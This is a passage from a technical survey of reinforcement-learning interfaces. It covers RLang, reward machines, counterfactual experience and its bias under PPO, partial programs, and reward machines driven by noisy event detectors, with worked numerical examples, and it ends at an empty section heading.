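The weight $\beta$ decreases during training. Suppose the advice is to go north and the untrained network gives each of the four directions a probability of 0.25. With $\beta = 0.8$, the agent goes north with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85. When $\beta$ has fallen to 0.1, the probability is 0.325 if the network still gives north a probability of 0.25, and higher if it has learned to prefer north. The Keepaway agents used a similar method, but with an added bonus for agreement.

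For tabular Q-learning, the knowledge went into the starting estimates. Value iteration on the program's partial model gives values for the states and actions the program covers, and the agent starts from these instead of 0. If the program describes the last three moves to the office and the discount factor is 0.9, those moves start at 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The robot then has a route to follow as soon as it comes within three cells of the office while carrying coffee. Q-learning's convergence guarantee still holds because it doesn't depend on the starting values.

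R-max received the model directly. It normally treats any action it hasn't tried often enough in a given state as if it led to the highest possible reward, so it keeps planning to try such actions. Once it has enough data on an action, it uses the observed results. An effect from the program can replace that data, so the agent doesn't have to try the action. On a floor of 100 cells, with and without coffee, there are 800 combinations of state and action, and a rule for moving north covers about a quarter of them.

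DOORmax, a relative of R-max, learns rules about objects, such as "going north moves the robot up one cell unless it is touching a wall on that side". Each rule applies to every cell where its condition holds. RLang's effects have much the same form, with a condition, an action and a change, so they fit into DOORmax more naturally than into a table of separate states.

### How neutral the language is

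In these demonstrations, the designer uses the same notation for very different algorithms, which saves work. Ten tasks and five algorithms require ten programs and five integrations, whereas hand-coding the knowledge for every pair could require fifty implementations. Reward machines offer a similar saving to designers of formal task languages.

But someone has to write those five integrations, and each involves decisions that the language doesn't settle. In the office program, the effect of going north doesn't specify whether the robot has coffee afterwards. R-max plans over complete states, so it can't use this effect as written. Its integration could assume that anything the program doesn't mention stays the same, which would be right almost everywhere but wrong for a step into a cell with coffee. The integration for PPO needs a schedule for $\beta$, and the one for Q-learning needs starting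 values for everything the program doesn't cover. The public code, brownirl's *RLang v0.2.5*, keeps agents adapted to use RLang in a folder separate from the parser.

Some languages avoid this problem by describing only an environment with states, actions and rewards, which every reinforcement learning algorithm accepts. RL language's *Tutorial for RL people* presents a language for writing simulated environments, and the user can choose any learning algorithm. pyRDDLGym, a tool that runs environments written in the planning language RDDL, comes with wrappers for two standard libraries of learning algorithms. RLang can also convey that a certain move is pointless or that a certain route is good, but standard algorithms have no input for such facts.

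The integration also determines how much harm a mistake does. Suppose the designer forgets that a wall blocks the way north from cell (4, 3). An agent with a Q-table starts with too high an estimate for going north. After it bumps into the wall a few times, the updates lower the estimate and the agent finds a way round. Standard R-max stops revising its model of an action once it counts the action as known. If the program has marked this move as known, the agent could plan a route through the wall and walk into it forever.

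Mistaken advice would waste some of the PPO agent's early episodes before its effect faded, whereas a mistaken action restriction would last, like an error in a partial program. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues write that background knowledge "need not be perfect or complete in order to be useful". That is true of the Q-learning agent in this example, but it would be true of R-max only if the integration kept checking the program against experience. A designer who doesn't know which algorithm will use the program can't tell how careful to be.

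### Tasks that depend on history

RLang's functions are Markov. A proposition depends only on the current state, a policy chooses actions from the current state, and even the most general functions depend only on a single step's state, action and next state. The office program works because its second line reads `has_coffee` from the state. If the environment supplies only the robot's cell, the state has no `has_coffee` factor, and RLang can't express the coffee reward. RLang's `main` policy also has no current line to serve as memory, unlike a partial program, because the agent evaluates the policy afresh at each step.

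The designer can fix this by adding the state of a reward machine to the environment's state and naming it with a declaration such as `Factor stage := S[2]`. Effects can then describe how the stage changes, for example from 0 to 1 when the robot enters a cell with coffee. An agent that plans with effects would start with a description of what each event does in every stage, which is the same information that CRM takes from the machine. A single factor with four values would be enough for patrolling A, B, C and D in order. RLang can describe this memory, but something else has to create and update it.

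### From English to RLang

*On the Relationship Between Structure in Natural Language*, which Rodriguez-Sanchez, Patel and Konidaris wrote before RLang, examined how verbs, nouns and adjectives relate to decision-process models of varying complexity. RLang is a natural target for translation from English because it can express many kinds of advice. "Going north moves you up one cell" is an effect, "get coffee first" is a policy or an option, and "don't step on the decorations" is an action restriction. A language for rewards alone could express only some of this advice directly.

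In *Informing Reinforcement Learning Agents by Grounding Language to Markov Decision Processes* (2024), Spiegel and colleagues translated English advice into RLang and wrote a new algorithm, RLang-Dyna-Q, that can use advice about transitions, rewards, policies and plans together. It builds on Dyna-Q, which does Q-learning on real steps and on extra steps simulated with a model. In two sets of experiments, translating advice into every element of the MDP significantly improved performance. Because the algorithm was designed for RLang, these results are stronger evidence that the language can express many kinds of useful advice than that it suits any learning algorithm.

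Language models can also advise a learner without a formal language in between. Toral and Lazebnik (2025) study this approach in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Convergence using Pre-trained Large Language Models as Tutors* because reward shaping and training curricula are often specific to one problem and need an expert to design them. With such a tutor, the designer doesn't have to write a program, but a designer who writes one in RLang can read it before training and notice errors such as the missing wall.

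A translation can be grammatical and still be useless to the agent. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey that sorts feedback in ordinary language by the part of the MDP it describes, finds that more detailed wording doesn't necessarily help an agent. The mapping from words to states, actions and rewards has to be precise enough to act on. In the office program, "don't step on the decorations" has an effect only because the designer has listed the cells where the decorations are. If somebody moves a vase, the advice is still good, but the restriction applies to the vase's old cell instead of its new one.

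## Do these interfaces survive a change of learning algorithm?

RLang needs separate integration code for each learning algorithm, and how much a description helps depends on that code. Reward machines and partial programs raise the same problem. Most of the evidence for them comes from Q-learning and its relatives, while many current systems use PPO or other methods that learn no Q-values. To say that an interface "survives" a change of algorithm can mean three different things:

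- The interface still defines the same task, so the same policies are best.
- The new algorithm can run with it.
- The agent still learns faster with it than without it.

Researchers often establish one of these and assume the others. For example, PPO can run without errors on training examples from CRM, but those examples can still push the policy in the wrong direction.

### The task usually stays the same

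A reward machine doesn't specify how the agent learns, and any algorithm for MDPs can run on the product states. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) gives Q-learning and DDPG as examples. The best route for the coffee robot is the same under DQN and PPO, provided both use the same discount factor.

That condition matters most for tasks that never end. In the earlier example, ordinary discounting at 0.9 favoured a policy with a 0.5 probability of visiting A forever over one certain to visit A every 100 steps. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) applies the discount only when the agent visits an accepting state, so the time between visits doesn't reduce the return. The reliable policy now scores 10 and the unreliable one 5. An implementation that accepts only one fixed discount factor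 can run with the same automaton, but it will rank the wrong policy higher.

### Why counterfactual experience suits off-policy learning

Suppose the robot stands in a corridor with the coffee to the west and the office to the east. Its policy is to go west with probability 0.8 and east with 0.2 when it has no coffee, and the reverse when it has coffee. When the robot takes a step without coffee, CRM uses that step to create a second example, in which the robot takes the same step with coffee.

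For Q-learning, this example is as good as a real one. The update for action $a$ in state $s$ and machine state $\bar u$ estimates

$$\sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\left[\bar r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',\bar u',a')\right]$$

where $\bar r$ and $\bar u'$ are the reward and next machine state that the machine gives for $\bar u$. The action is fixed before the sum begins, so its origin doesn't matter. Only $s'$ is random, and its probabilities don't depend on the machine state. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) uses the same reasoning for machines that read the environment state directly. Its algorithm does what Q-learning does on the product, except that it updates several product states in parallel, so it converges under the same conditions.

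DDPG and SAC can also use these examples. They train their Q-functions on stored steps in much the same way. To improve the policy, they take a stored state, compute the action the current policy would choose there instead of using the stored action, and adjust the policy towards actions with higher Q-values.

### Why it biases policy gradients

On-policy methods such as PPO adjust the policy directly. They build on the policy gradient theorem, which Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, state for ordinary MDPs. With the machine state added, it becomes

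$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t,u_t)\; Q^\pi(s_t,u_t,a_t)\right]$$

The expectation is over actions the policy chooses in machine state $u_t$. In a counterfactual example, the policy chose the action for a different machine state, so the average is wrong.

The corridor shows how wrong. Let a single parameter $\theta$ be the log-odds of going east with coffee. At the current probabilities, the gradient of the log-probability is 0.2 for east and −0.8 for west. Suppose that with coffee, going east is worth 1 and going west, which is a detour, is worth 0.8. With actions drawn from the right policy, the average update is

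$$0.8 \times 0.2 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-0.8) \times 0.8 = 0.032$$

This is positive, so the robot becomes more likely to go east. With actions drawn from the policy for the robot without coffee, the average is

$$0.2 \times 0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times (-0.8) \times 0.8 = -0.472$$

The robot now learns to avoid the better direction, simply because the examples contain so many steps west.

PPO reduces this problem by using a critic to subtract the state's average value, here 0.96, so that an action is reinforced only if it does better than average. The correct update is still 0.032, and the counterfactual one becomes 0.104, which has the right direction but is more than three times too large. This correction depends on an accurate critic and on having only two actions. With more actions, or with a network that shares parameters between states, errors of this size could change the direction too.

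If PPO evaluates the step by what happened afterwards, it introduces a further error. The real robot had no coffee, so it probably kept walking west. In the counterfactual episode, a robot with coffee then walks away from the office, and its return is low because every later action came from the policy for the wrong machine state.

### What it costs to correct the bias

The standard correction, importance sampling, multiplies each example by the ratio of the two probabilities:

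$$w = \frac{\pi(a|s,\bar u)}{\pi(a|s,u)}$$

Here $u$ is the real machine state and $\bar u$ the counterfactual one. The weight is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for a step west and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for a step east. After weighting, west counts for 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 and east for 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which are the probabilities for a robot with coffee.

To correct a longer stretch, the agent has to multiply the weights of all the steps in it. Ten steps west with these probabilities have a weight of $0.25^{10}$, or about one in a million, so the agent learns almost nothing from them. Ten steps east have a weight of about a million, but the robot takes them only about once in ten million attempts. The weights still average exactly 1, but their standard deviation is about 360. Estimating that average with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 13 million stretches.

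With an accurate critic, the agent can correct one step at a time and avoid the product of weights. But the examples still come from places the robot visited without coffee, which may not be where it goes with coffee. PPO's clipping is also a problem because it stops encouraging an action once the action's probability ratio rises above a limit, often 1.2. If the weight enters PPO's formula as part of this ratio, a good step east starts with a ratio of 4 and produces no update, so the agent discards the examples that would help it most.

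A designer can avoid the correction by starting some episodes with the machine in a later state. The coffee robot could begin with the machine in "has coffee" and choose its own actions from there. Voloshin and colleagues describe a 2020 method by Wang and colleagues that does this with an automaton. The data are on-policy, but each example requires a real step, whereas CRM's extra examples need no additional steps.

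### A test with PPO

Voloshin and colleagues gave counterfactual experience to PPO, and it sometimes helped. Q-learning can learn from separate steps, but PPO needs the rewards that follow each step, so their method rebuilds whole episodes. It keeps the robot's positions and actions, starts the automaton in each possible state, and computes the later automaton states from the events. Where the automaton allows a guess, such as that the robot will stay in yellow from now on, the method also adds versions of the episode with the guess made at different times.

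Each experiment was run ten times and compared every algorithm with and without the extra episodes. In Flatworld, a plane with coloured zones, the extra episodes clearly sped up PPO on both tasks. One task was to stay in the yellow zone, and the other was to alternate between yellow and red while avoiding blue. In Carlo, a simple driving simulator where the car had to circle a track without crashing, the extra episodes gave no clear benefit. The paper describes how to include the automaton guesses in PPO's probabilities, but no correction for actions chosen in another automaton state.

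The Flatworld result does not refute the derivation, because the bias may have been small there. PPO chose continuous actions from a normal distribution whose standard deviation started at 1.8. If the policies for two automaton states have means 1 apart, an action at the mean of one has a weight of 0.86 for the other, so leaving out the correction makes little difference. The standard deviation could later fall to 0.3 or 0.1, depending on the task. At 0.3, the same action has a weight of about 0.004, but by then the agent may have learned most of the task.

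In Carlo, the standard deviation started at 0.5, which gives a weight of 0.14, and episodes lasted 500 steps instead of 20 or 50. That fits an explanation based on bias. But a car that drives round the track reaches both target zones whatever the automaton state, so the agent may also have had little to learn from the extra episodes. Three PPO experiments are too few to separate these explanations. The results show that uncorrected counterfactual experience can help an on-policy learner, at least on short tasks with a lot of random exploration.

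### What remains for PPO

PPO can take the machine state as an input without correction because it always receives the real state. The state gives the policy the memory it needs, and Varricchione and colleagues' agents with stacks and most policies that follow LTL formulas already rely on it.

Potential-based shaping also remains safe, but it may help PPO less than it helps Q-learning. As in the coffee example, the shaping rewards from any step on have the same discounted total, $-\Phi(u_t)$, whatever the agent does next. Once the critic has learned the average return, subtracting its estimate cancels this total, and the update is the same as without shaping. Shaping can speed up PPO only while the critic is inaccurate, by making the early estimates better or less noisy. A badly chosen potential can make them worse.

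Ordinary rewards for completing a stage, such as 0.1 for collecting the coffee, give PPO a stronger signal but may change which policy is best.

The work on machines written by language models shows which parts are easiest to move. Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, used such machines with DQN, PPO, SAC and Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. They kept three parts throughout:

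- the code that detects events
- a numerical encoding of the current stage's description, which the policy receives as input
- the machine's reward, which they added to the environment's reward

Their DQN algorithm stores only real steps, so it leaves out counterfactual experience even though DQN could use it. The results therefore support the claim that a machine can provide memory and reward under different learning algorithms, but not that the methods that exploit its transitions also carry over. They also don't isolate the effect of the algorithm, because the researchers changed the tasks along with it, using DQN in small grids, PPO in a Minecraft-like world, SAC for robot arms and Rainbow for learning several grid tasks at once.

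Adding the machine's reward also makes it harder to tell whether the task stays the same. Creus Castanver and colleagues argue that the best policy doesn't change if no loop in the machine has a positive total reward and the final reward exceeds anything the agent can collect without finishing. In one machine, picking up a key adds 0.1 and losing it subtracts 0.1, so the loop totals 0. But with a discount factor of 0.99, losing the key ten steps later subtracts only about 0.09, as valued at the start of the loop. The loop now has a small positive value, so the designer has to rely on the final reward being large enough under the algorithm's discount factor.

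### Separate networks and continuous actions

QRM shows that an interface can fail with a new algorithm, even an off-policy one, because of how it was built into the original algorithm. QRM updates one of its separate Q-functions by finding the best next action according to another. This is easy when the agent has four directions to compare, but with six continuous joint forces it can't compare every action, so it needs DDPG's policy network to propose one.

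QRM for DDPG would probably need a policy network and a Q-network for every machine state, plus the slowly updated copy of each that DDPG uses for stability. The task of running to F has six machine states, so it would need 24 networks. Toro Icarte and colleagues found it unclear how to combine the two methods and left QRM out of their HalfCheetah experiments, though the mathematics doesn't seem to rule out the combination. CRM avoids the problem by using one set of networks for all machine states.

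HRM also depends on off-policy learning, because each option learns from steps that other options chose. With PPO, each option could learn only from its own steps, unless the designer added the same weights as for CRM. The options would still divide the task into stages, but the agent would lose much of the shared experience that helps HRM learn quickly.

### When the agent can't see everything

Off-policy learning is not enough if the agent sees only part of the environment. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a world of three rooms and a hallway. Pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear in either the green or the blue room, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for eating it. The agent sees only the room it is in, so it uses the machine state to remember whether it has pressed the button and which rooms it has checked.

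Suppose the agent enters the green room 100 times before pressing the button, and the room is always empty. It then enters 20 times as its first check after pressing the button, and finds a cookie 10 times. The true chance of finding one at that stage is 50%. But if the agent shares all its experience between machine states, it finds a cookie in only 10 of 120 examples, or about 8%, so it will undervalue the green room whatever its learning rate.

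The derivation for Q-learning fails here because it assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent's next observation also depends on where the cookie is, and the machine state carries information about that. Importance weights for the actions don't help, since the agent may have chosen "enter the green room" with the same probability in both cases. The researchers extended QRM to such environments but say they only partly address this bias.

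*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* limits sharing experience to automaton states in which the environment behaves alike. This works only if the agent groups the states correctly. If it predicts the wrong group, a single step gives a false example to every state in that group. The paper's algorithm leaves counterfactual updates off by default.

### Partial programs without Q-learning

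Partial programs don't generate counterfactual examples, so the argument against using CRM with PPO doesn't apply to them. The agent acts at each choice point and learns from the result, which is on-policy if the current policy made the choice. But Parr, Russell and their colleagues built their algorithms around Q-values, so a designer who wants to use PPO would have to adapt them.

The time between choices varies. PPO's critic normally compares the value of a state with the next reward and the discounted value of the next state. At choice points, it would use the accumulated reward $R$ and discount $B$ from HAMQ-learning instead:

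$$\delta = R + B\,V(\omega') - V(\omega)$$

In the earlier corridor example, $R$ was −2.71, $B$ was 0.729 and the next choice point was worth 10. If the critic values the current choice point at 4, then $\delta$ is 0.58, so the agent should make that choice more often. An implementation that discounts once per decision would use 0.9 instead of 0.729 and overestimate the benefit.

The available choices also change as the program runs. A taxi program may offer a choice of three passengers at one point and four directions at another, while a standard policy network has a fixed set of outputs. The designer can give each choice point its own outputs, or set the probability of unavailable choices to 0. PPO must apply the same restriction when it compares the old and new policies, or its probability ratios will be wrong.

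ALisp's division of Q-values into three parts has no direct counterpart in a policy network, which outputs probabilities rather than a sum of values. But some of the reasoning behind the division still applies. An exit value that is the same for every direction doesn't change the average policy gradient, so the agent can ignore it when learning directions.

These changes look manageable, but the main papers on partial programs don't test them, because their agents all use value-based learning. The closest experiment is Andreas and colleagues' work on policy sketches, which trained separate sub-policies with an actor-critic method. It shows that a designer's division of the task can help with policy gradients, but it doesn't test programs with branches, variables and choices of different lengths.

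### Learning a model of the environment

Model-based agents can use a reward machine more directly than Q-learning agents can, because planning with the machine and a learned model serves the same purpose as CRM without storing counterfactual examples. Lin and Zhang's regret bound is the best theoretical evidence for this. It also covers machines with random transitions. For deterministic machines, it improves on the best earlier bound by a factor of about $\sqrt{H}$, where $H$ is the number of steps per episode, or about 7 for 50-step episodes.

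A model could also remove the bias from policy gradients. The agent can start a simulated episode in any combination of environment state and machine state, then choose each action with the policy for the current combination. The simulated data are on-policy, so they need no importance weights. This should work for neural models as well as tables, but only if the model can predict the events that drive the machine. A model that produces realistic images of the office but fails to predict when the robot steps on a decoration would train the policy on the wrong task.

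### Critic-free training of language models

Reinforcement learning for language models rarely uses the methods that suit CRM. According to the survey by Yang and colleagues, most research uses policy gradients without a critic and scores complete responses, while value-based and off-policy actor-critic methods remain largely unexplored. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), one of the dominant methods, samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average.

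For a language-model agent, the state is the prompt and all the text so far, so the reward machine's state is usually redundant as memory. If the agent has fetched the coffee, its transcript already records this. A short statement of the current stage may still help the agent keep track of a long task.

The transcript also makes counterfactual experience hard to use, even with an off-policy method. CRM would have to pair a state in which the agent has coffee with a transcript in which the robot never found any. The agent will never encounter that combination, so learning about it is of little use. A designer could rewrite the transcript to match, but then the model's later words might no longer make sense.

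Potential-based shaping has no effect on methods that score only complete responses. Every attempt starts in the same machine state and ends with a potential of 0, so shaping changes each total by the same amount. Subtracting the group's average removes that change.

Rewarding separate stages can help, though. Suppose an errand has three stages and four attempts complete 0, 1, 1 and 2 of them. If only the finished errand earns a reward, all four attempts score 0 and the model learns nothing. If each stage earns a third of a point, the scores differ from their average by −1/3, 0, 0 and +1/3, so the model learns from the best attempt. The designer then has to check that the model can't earn more by repeating a stage than by finishing the errand.

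These conclusions follow from how the methods work. The papers that introduced and extended counterfactual experience don't test it with GRPO, and the survey's account of neglected methods doesn't show that reward machines would fill the gap.

### Several objectives at once

Recent work on multi-objective learning changes both the algorithm and the form of the reward. In *Leveraging Reward Machines for Efficient Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Aronis, Dastani and colleagues (2026) give each objective its own reward machine and run the machines in parallel. After each step, the agent receives a list of rewards, one per objective. It looks for the Pareto front, the set of results that no policy can improve on for one objective without doing worse on another.

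CRM carries over easily. For each combined machine state, the machines give the next state and the list of rewards, and any off-policy multi-objective algorithm can learn from the resulting example. The researchers tested it with Pareto Q-learning, which stores a set of possible trade-offs for each action instead of a single value. The environment was a 5-by-5 grid with two buttons, A and B. One objective rewarded the sequence A, B, B and the other rewarded B, A, A. Each method trained for 50,000 steps, with 30 runs per task.

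CRM sped up learning on every task. When the agent could complete the first sequence only once but repeat the second forever, ordinary Pareto Q-learning found only a couple of the best trade-offs, while the version with CRM found all of them. When both sequences could repeat, CRM again found all the best trade-offs but ended with a lower score on hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of results the policies cover. The researchers attribute the lower score to their evaluation, which stopped episodes after 200 steps, cutting short policies that CRM had optimised for the long run. CRM also took much more computing time.

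The machines still define the rewards correctly, but the product state is no longer enough to choose the best action. In one task, completing A, B, B ends the episode, so the agent has to decide how many times to repeat the other sequence first. Five repetitions and ten are both reasonable trade-offs, but the machines don't count repetitions, so the agent needs additional memory to track which trade-off it is pursuing.

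Aronis and colleagues write that HRM and automated shaping do not generalise naturally to several objectives. Shaping, for instance, needs a single best value for each machine state, but with several objectives each state has a set of trade-offs. They extend CRM to a new kind of off-policy learning on a small deterministic grid, but do not test it on-policy and leave policy-gradient methods to future work.

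### Interfaces and algorithm families compared

In the table, "tested" means at least one experiment has tried the combination, "proved" means a theorem covers it, and "inferred" means the conclusion comes from the arguments above, without an experiment to support it.

| Interface | Off-policy | On-policy | Model-based | Critic-free, for language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine state as input | Tested: runs | Tested: runs | Proved for finite states | Inferred: often redundant |
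| Counterfactual experience (CRM) | Tested: usually faster | Tested: mixed results, biased without correction | Inferred: planning does the same job | Inferred: conflicts with the transcript |
| Separate Q-functions (QRM) | Tested with Q-learning and DQN, unclear with DDPG | Inferred: no direct use | Inferred: unnecessary | Inferred: no direct use |
| One option per transition (HRM) | Tested: fast, sometimes suboptimal | Inferred: runs with less sharing | Inferred: runs | Inferred: runs with a reward per stage |
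| Potential-based shaping | Tested: helped in grids, not in continuous environments | Inferred: safe, uncertain gain | Inferred: little to add | Inferred: no effect on complete responses |
| Partial program | Tested with Q-learning: faster | Inferred: runs with changes | Tested: faster planning | Inferred: runs with changes |
| Program or formula as instruction | Tested: runs | Tested: runs | Inferred: runs | Inferred: runs as part of the prompt |
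| RLang description | Tested with Q-learning and DQN | Tested with PPO | Tested with R-max | Inferred: needs a new integration |

### An experiment that would settle the matter

Most of these tests changed the algorithm and the environment together, or used only one algorithm. A better experiment would keep the tasks, reward machines and event detectors the same and change only the learning algorithm. It could compare Double DQN with PPO in an environment with discrete actions, and SAC with PPO in one with continuous actions.

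Each learner would train with the machine's reward alone, then with the machine state as input, and then with shaping or counterfactual experience added. PPO would need versions with and without importance weights. Another group should receive extra updates on real steps, because CRM might otherwise look better by doing more computation. A recurrent network without the machine state would show how much of the benefit comes from memory.

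The most useful measure would be how much each interface reduces the number of training steps each learner needs. Suppose double DQN reaches 90% success after 1,000,000 steps without CRM and 200,000 with it, while PPO needs 2,000,000 and 1,800,000. CRM then reduces training steps by 80% for double DQN and 10% for PPO. Comparing the two learners' final scores would not show this difference.

The tasks should include a corridor with the coffee and the office at opposite ends, and a one-way loop that passes both. In the corridor, the two machine states require opposite actions, so uncorrected counterfactual experience should increasingly bias PPO's updates as its policies for the two states diverge. In the loop, both states require the same actions, so the bias should be small. If CRM helped PPO equally in both tasks, the bias would matter much less in practice than the derivation suggests.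 If it helped only in the loop, designers using CRM with PPO could share experience only between stages that call for similar behaviour.

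## Where the events come from: labelling functions and their errors

Nearly all work on reward machines assumes that a labelling function reports events such as "coffee picked up" without mistakes. This assumption is safe in a simulated grid, because the code can look up the robot's cell. A physical robot has to detect events with a camera, a touch sensor or a trained classifier, all of which are sometimes wrong.

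### What one false report does

Suppose the robot passes a brown vase and the detector reports coffee. The office machine moves from $u_0$ to $u_1$, and no event can move it back. The policy for $u_1$ then sends the robot to the office without coffee. The machine state stays wrong for the rest of the episode unless the robot happens to pick up real coffee on the way.

A missed report is easier to recover from, because the machine stays in $u_0$ and the robot can leave the coffee cell and enter it again. A false decoration report ends the episode. A false office report has no effect before the robot has coffee, but afterwards it ends the episode with a reward of 1 for a delivery that never happened.

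If the training reward comes from the same reports, errors also change what the robot learns. When the vase is closer than the coffee, the best policy may be to visit the vase and then the office. Counterfactual experience spreads the errors further. If the detector falsely reports the office while the robot has no coffee, the real example is harmless, but the counterfactual example for $u_1$ receives a reward of 1.

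Even a good detector makes mistakes over a long episode. If each step has an independent 1% chance of an error, the chance of at least one error in 100 steps is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

With three such detectors, for coffee, the office and decorations, it is about 95%.

Many of these errors do no harm. *RM-VLM* measured their effect by flipping labels at random in GeoGrid, an 8-by-8 grid with coloured shapes and five kinds of event. The task was to visit six objects, with rules about the order of their colours. When the agent treated every label as correct, flipping 2% of labels put the machine in a wrong state in 46% of episodes. For comparison, a 20-step episode has 100 labels, so at that rate 87% of such episodes would contain at least one wrong label.

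Rare events cause another problem. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* works through an office of 108 cells, two of which have coffee. The sensor detects coffee in 99% of visits to a coffee cell and gives a false report in 1% of visits to other cells. If the robot is equally likely to be in any cell, the probability that a coffee report is true is

$$\frac{0.99 \times 2/108}{0.99 \times 2/108 + 0.01 \times 106/108} \approx 0.65$$

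About a third of the coffee reports are therefore false, even though the sensor is 99% accurate.

### Keeping a belief over machine states

Instead of committing to one machine state, the agent can keep a belief, which gives a probability for each state. After each step, it updates the belief $b_t$ by

$$b_{t+1}(u') = \sum_{u}\sum_{\sigma} b_t(u)\,P(\sigma)\,\mathbf{1}[\delta_u(u,\sigma)=u']$$

Here $P(\sigma)$ is the probability that exactly the events in $\sigma$ occurred, given the detector's output. The last factor is 1 if those events move the machine from $u$ to $u'$, and 0 otherwise. After one coffee report in the example, the belief is 0.65 for "has coffee" and 0.35 for "no coffee". The policy receives both numbers, so it can learn to visit another coffee cell before going to the office.

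The formula treats every report as new evidence. If the robot bumps into a wall, stays in the same cell and gets the same report twice more, its belief that it has coffee rises to 0.88 and then 0.96. But if the sensor has mistaken a vase for coffee, looking at the vase again adds no information.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, show how this misleads an agent. In one grid, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it can't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. If a cell has a 30% chance of containing gold, the formula gives the robot a 51% chance of having gold after two digs there and 97% after ten. Agents using the formula dug in the same cell repeatedly. Agents that treated any probability of at least 50% as certain often dug up pyrite from a nearby cell rated at 60% and went straight to the depot.

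The paper's alternative is to train a recurrent network to predict the machine state from the whole history, so that the network can learn which reports depend on one another. Li and colleagues compared the methods in three more environments, using PPO and eight runs per method:

- In Traffic Light, the agent has to fetch a package and return without running a red light. Its camera faces forwards. Agents that took reports at face value often reversed through the red light, which the camera couldn't see.
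- In Kitchen, the agent has to make sure that three chores are done before it leaves the house. Agents using the formula often stayed in the entrance hall, where each step raised their estimate that the chores were already done.
- In Colour Matching, a simulated robot car has to touch a pillar of the named colour, with 18 possible colours, and then enter a portal.

Agents with the history network learned about as fast and scored about as well as agents that knew the true events. Recurrent PPO, which had memory but no reward machine, made little progress.

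The comparison with recurrent PPO is not quite even, because the history network had first trained on 2,000 episodes per environment, up to 3.7 million steps, labelled with the true events and machine states. The network also predicts the states of only one machine, so it needs retraining if the designer writes a new machine over the same events, though a computer can relabel the stored episodes. Since a random policy collected these episodes, they may contain few examples of a long task's later stages.

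Li and colleagues also tried GPT-4o as an event detector for Traffic Light, without training it for the task. On recorded episodes, it was nearly as useful for tracking the machine state as a detector trained on true labels. They did not train a policy with it.

### Learning a machine from noisy labels

Methods that infer a reward machine from clean records usually look for one that fits every episode. With a noisy detector, they would add states and transitions to explain sensor errors. Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, proposed a method called Prob-IRM that can leave some records unexplained:

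1. The detector gives a probability for each event at each step. Prob-IRM uses these probabilities to sample several definite versions of each episode.
2. It marks each version as a success, a failure or unfinished, according to how the episode really ended.
3. A logic-based search program looks for the machine with the lowest total cost, which is its size plus a penalty for each version it classifies wrongly.
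4. The agent trains with this machine and a belief over its states. If the belief at the end of episodes disagrees too much with the real outcomes, the search runs again.

Parać and colleagues tested the method with tabular Q-learning on random office maps. When only the detectors for the first events in the task were noisy, agents often did as well as agents with a handwritten machine. They did worse on the coffee and mail task when only 50% of the noisy detectors' reports were correct, and on the task of visiting A, B, C and D when 80% or 50% were correct. When the detectors for coffee, the office and decorations were all noisy, the method was reliable only if at least about 75% of their reports were correct. At 50%, experiments did not finish within 24 hours.

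The 2026 version, in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, uses PPO and adds three water world tasks. At 80%, it still matched the handwritten reward machine on coffee delivery and on coffee and mail, and nearly matched it on the water world tasks. It did worse on A, B, C and D because of one difficult set of maps. Recurrent PPO did not solve any of the office tasks, and an earlier method for learning reward machines, which ignored noise, did much worse once labels were noisy.

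Longer sequences remain a problem. At 80%, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, but began to struggle with four and did very badly with five. If each report has an independent 80% chance of being correct, all the reports are right in 51% of three-event sequences but only 33% of five-event ones.

In one test, the learned machine did better than the correct one. All three coffee-task detectors were noisy, and small probabilities of false coffee and office reports added up over each episode. With the correct machine, the belief that the task was over could pass 50% too soon and end the episode. The learned machine slowed this build-up. So a designer who understands the task perfectly may still write a machine that doesn't suit the robot's sensors.

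The most realistic test replaced the artificial noise with classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. Their average F1 score, which reflects both missed events and false reports, ranged from 0.59 for decorations to 0.95 for mail. Agents with learned machines did only slightly worse than agents with the handwritten one, but neither group learned the coffee task well.

### Conditions on raw observations

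*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* removes the separate labelling function. Each transition has a condition on the observed variables. For an office in column 4 and row 5, the condition could be

$$4 \le x < 5 \;\wedge\; 5 \le y < 6$$

With a symbolic reward machine, the environment has to supply only its usual state and reward, because the machine contains the checks that would otherwise be in the labelling function. In the paper's tests, agents with symbolic machines scored exactly the same as agents with ordinary reward machines when both used the same random seeds.

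The tests used discrete and continuous office worlds and a version of Mountain Car. In this version, the car had to climb the hill on its right, return to the middle and nearly stop, and then climb the hill on its left. Agents with either kind of machine reached the best possible score in the discrete office and good scores in the continuous environments. Q-learning without memory and DQN with the last 100 states as input did worse.

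The designer can also leave the numbers in the conditions blank. The LSRM algorithm stores each episode whose rewards contradict its current machine. A constraint solver then looks for a machine and a set of boundaries that reproduce all the stored rewards. In the continuous office environment, LSRM located the boundaries of one office to within about 0.002 of a cell's width.

None of these tests included noisy readings. Because the solver must match every stored reward exactly, a reading that put the robot on the wrong side of a boundary could force the solver to add an unnecessary condition or state. Camera images are harder still, since few designers could define "coffee" as a condition on individual pixels. Symbolic machines therefore suit robots with reliable coordinates, for which a labelling function is also fairly easy to write.

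### Recognising events in images

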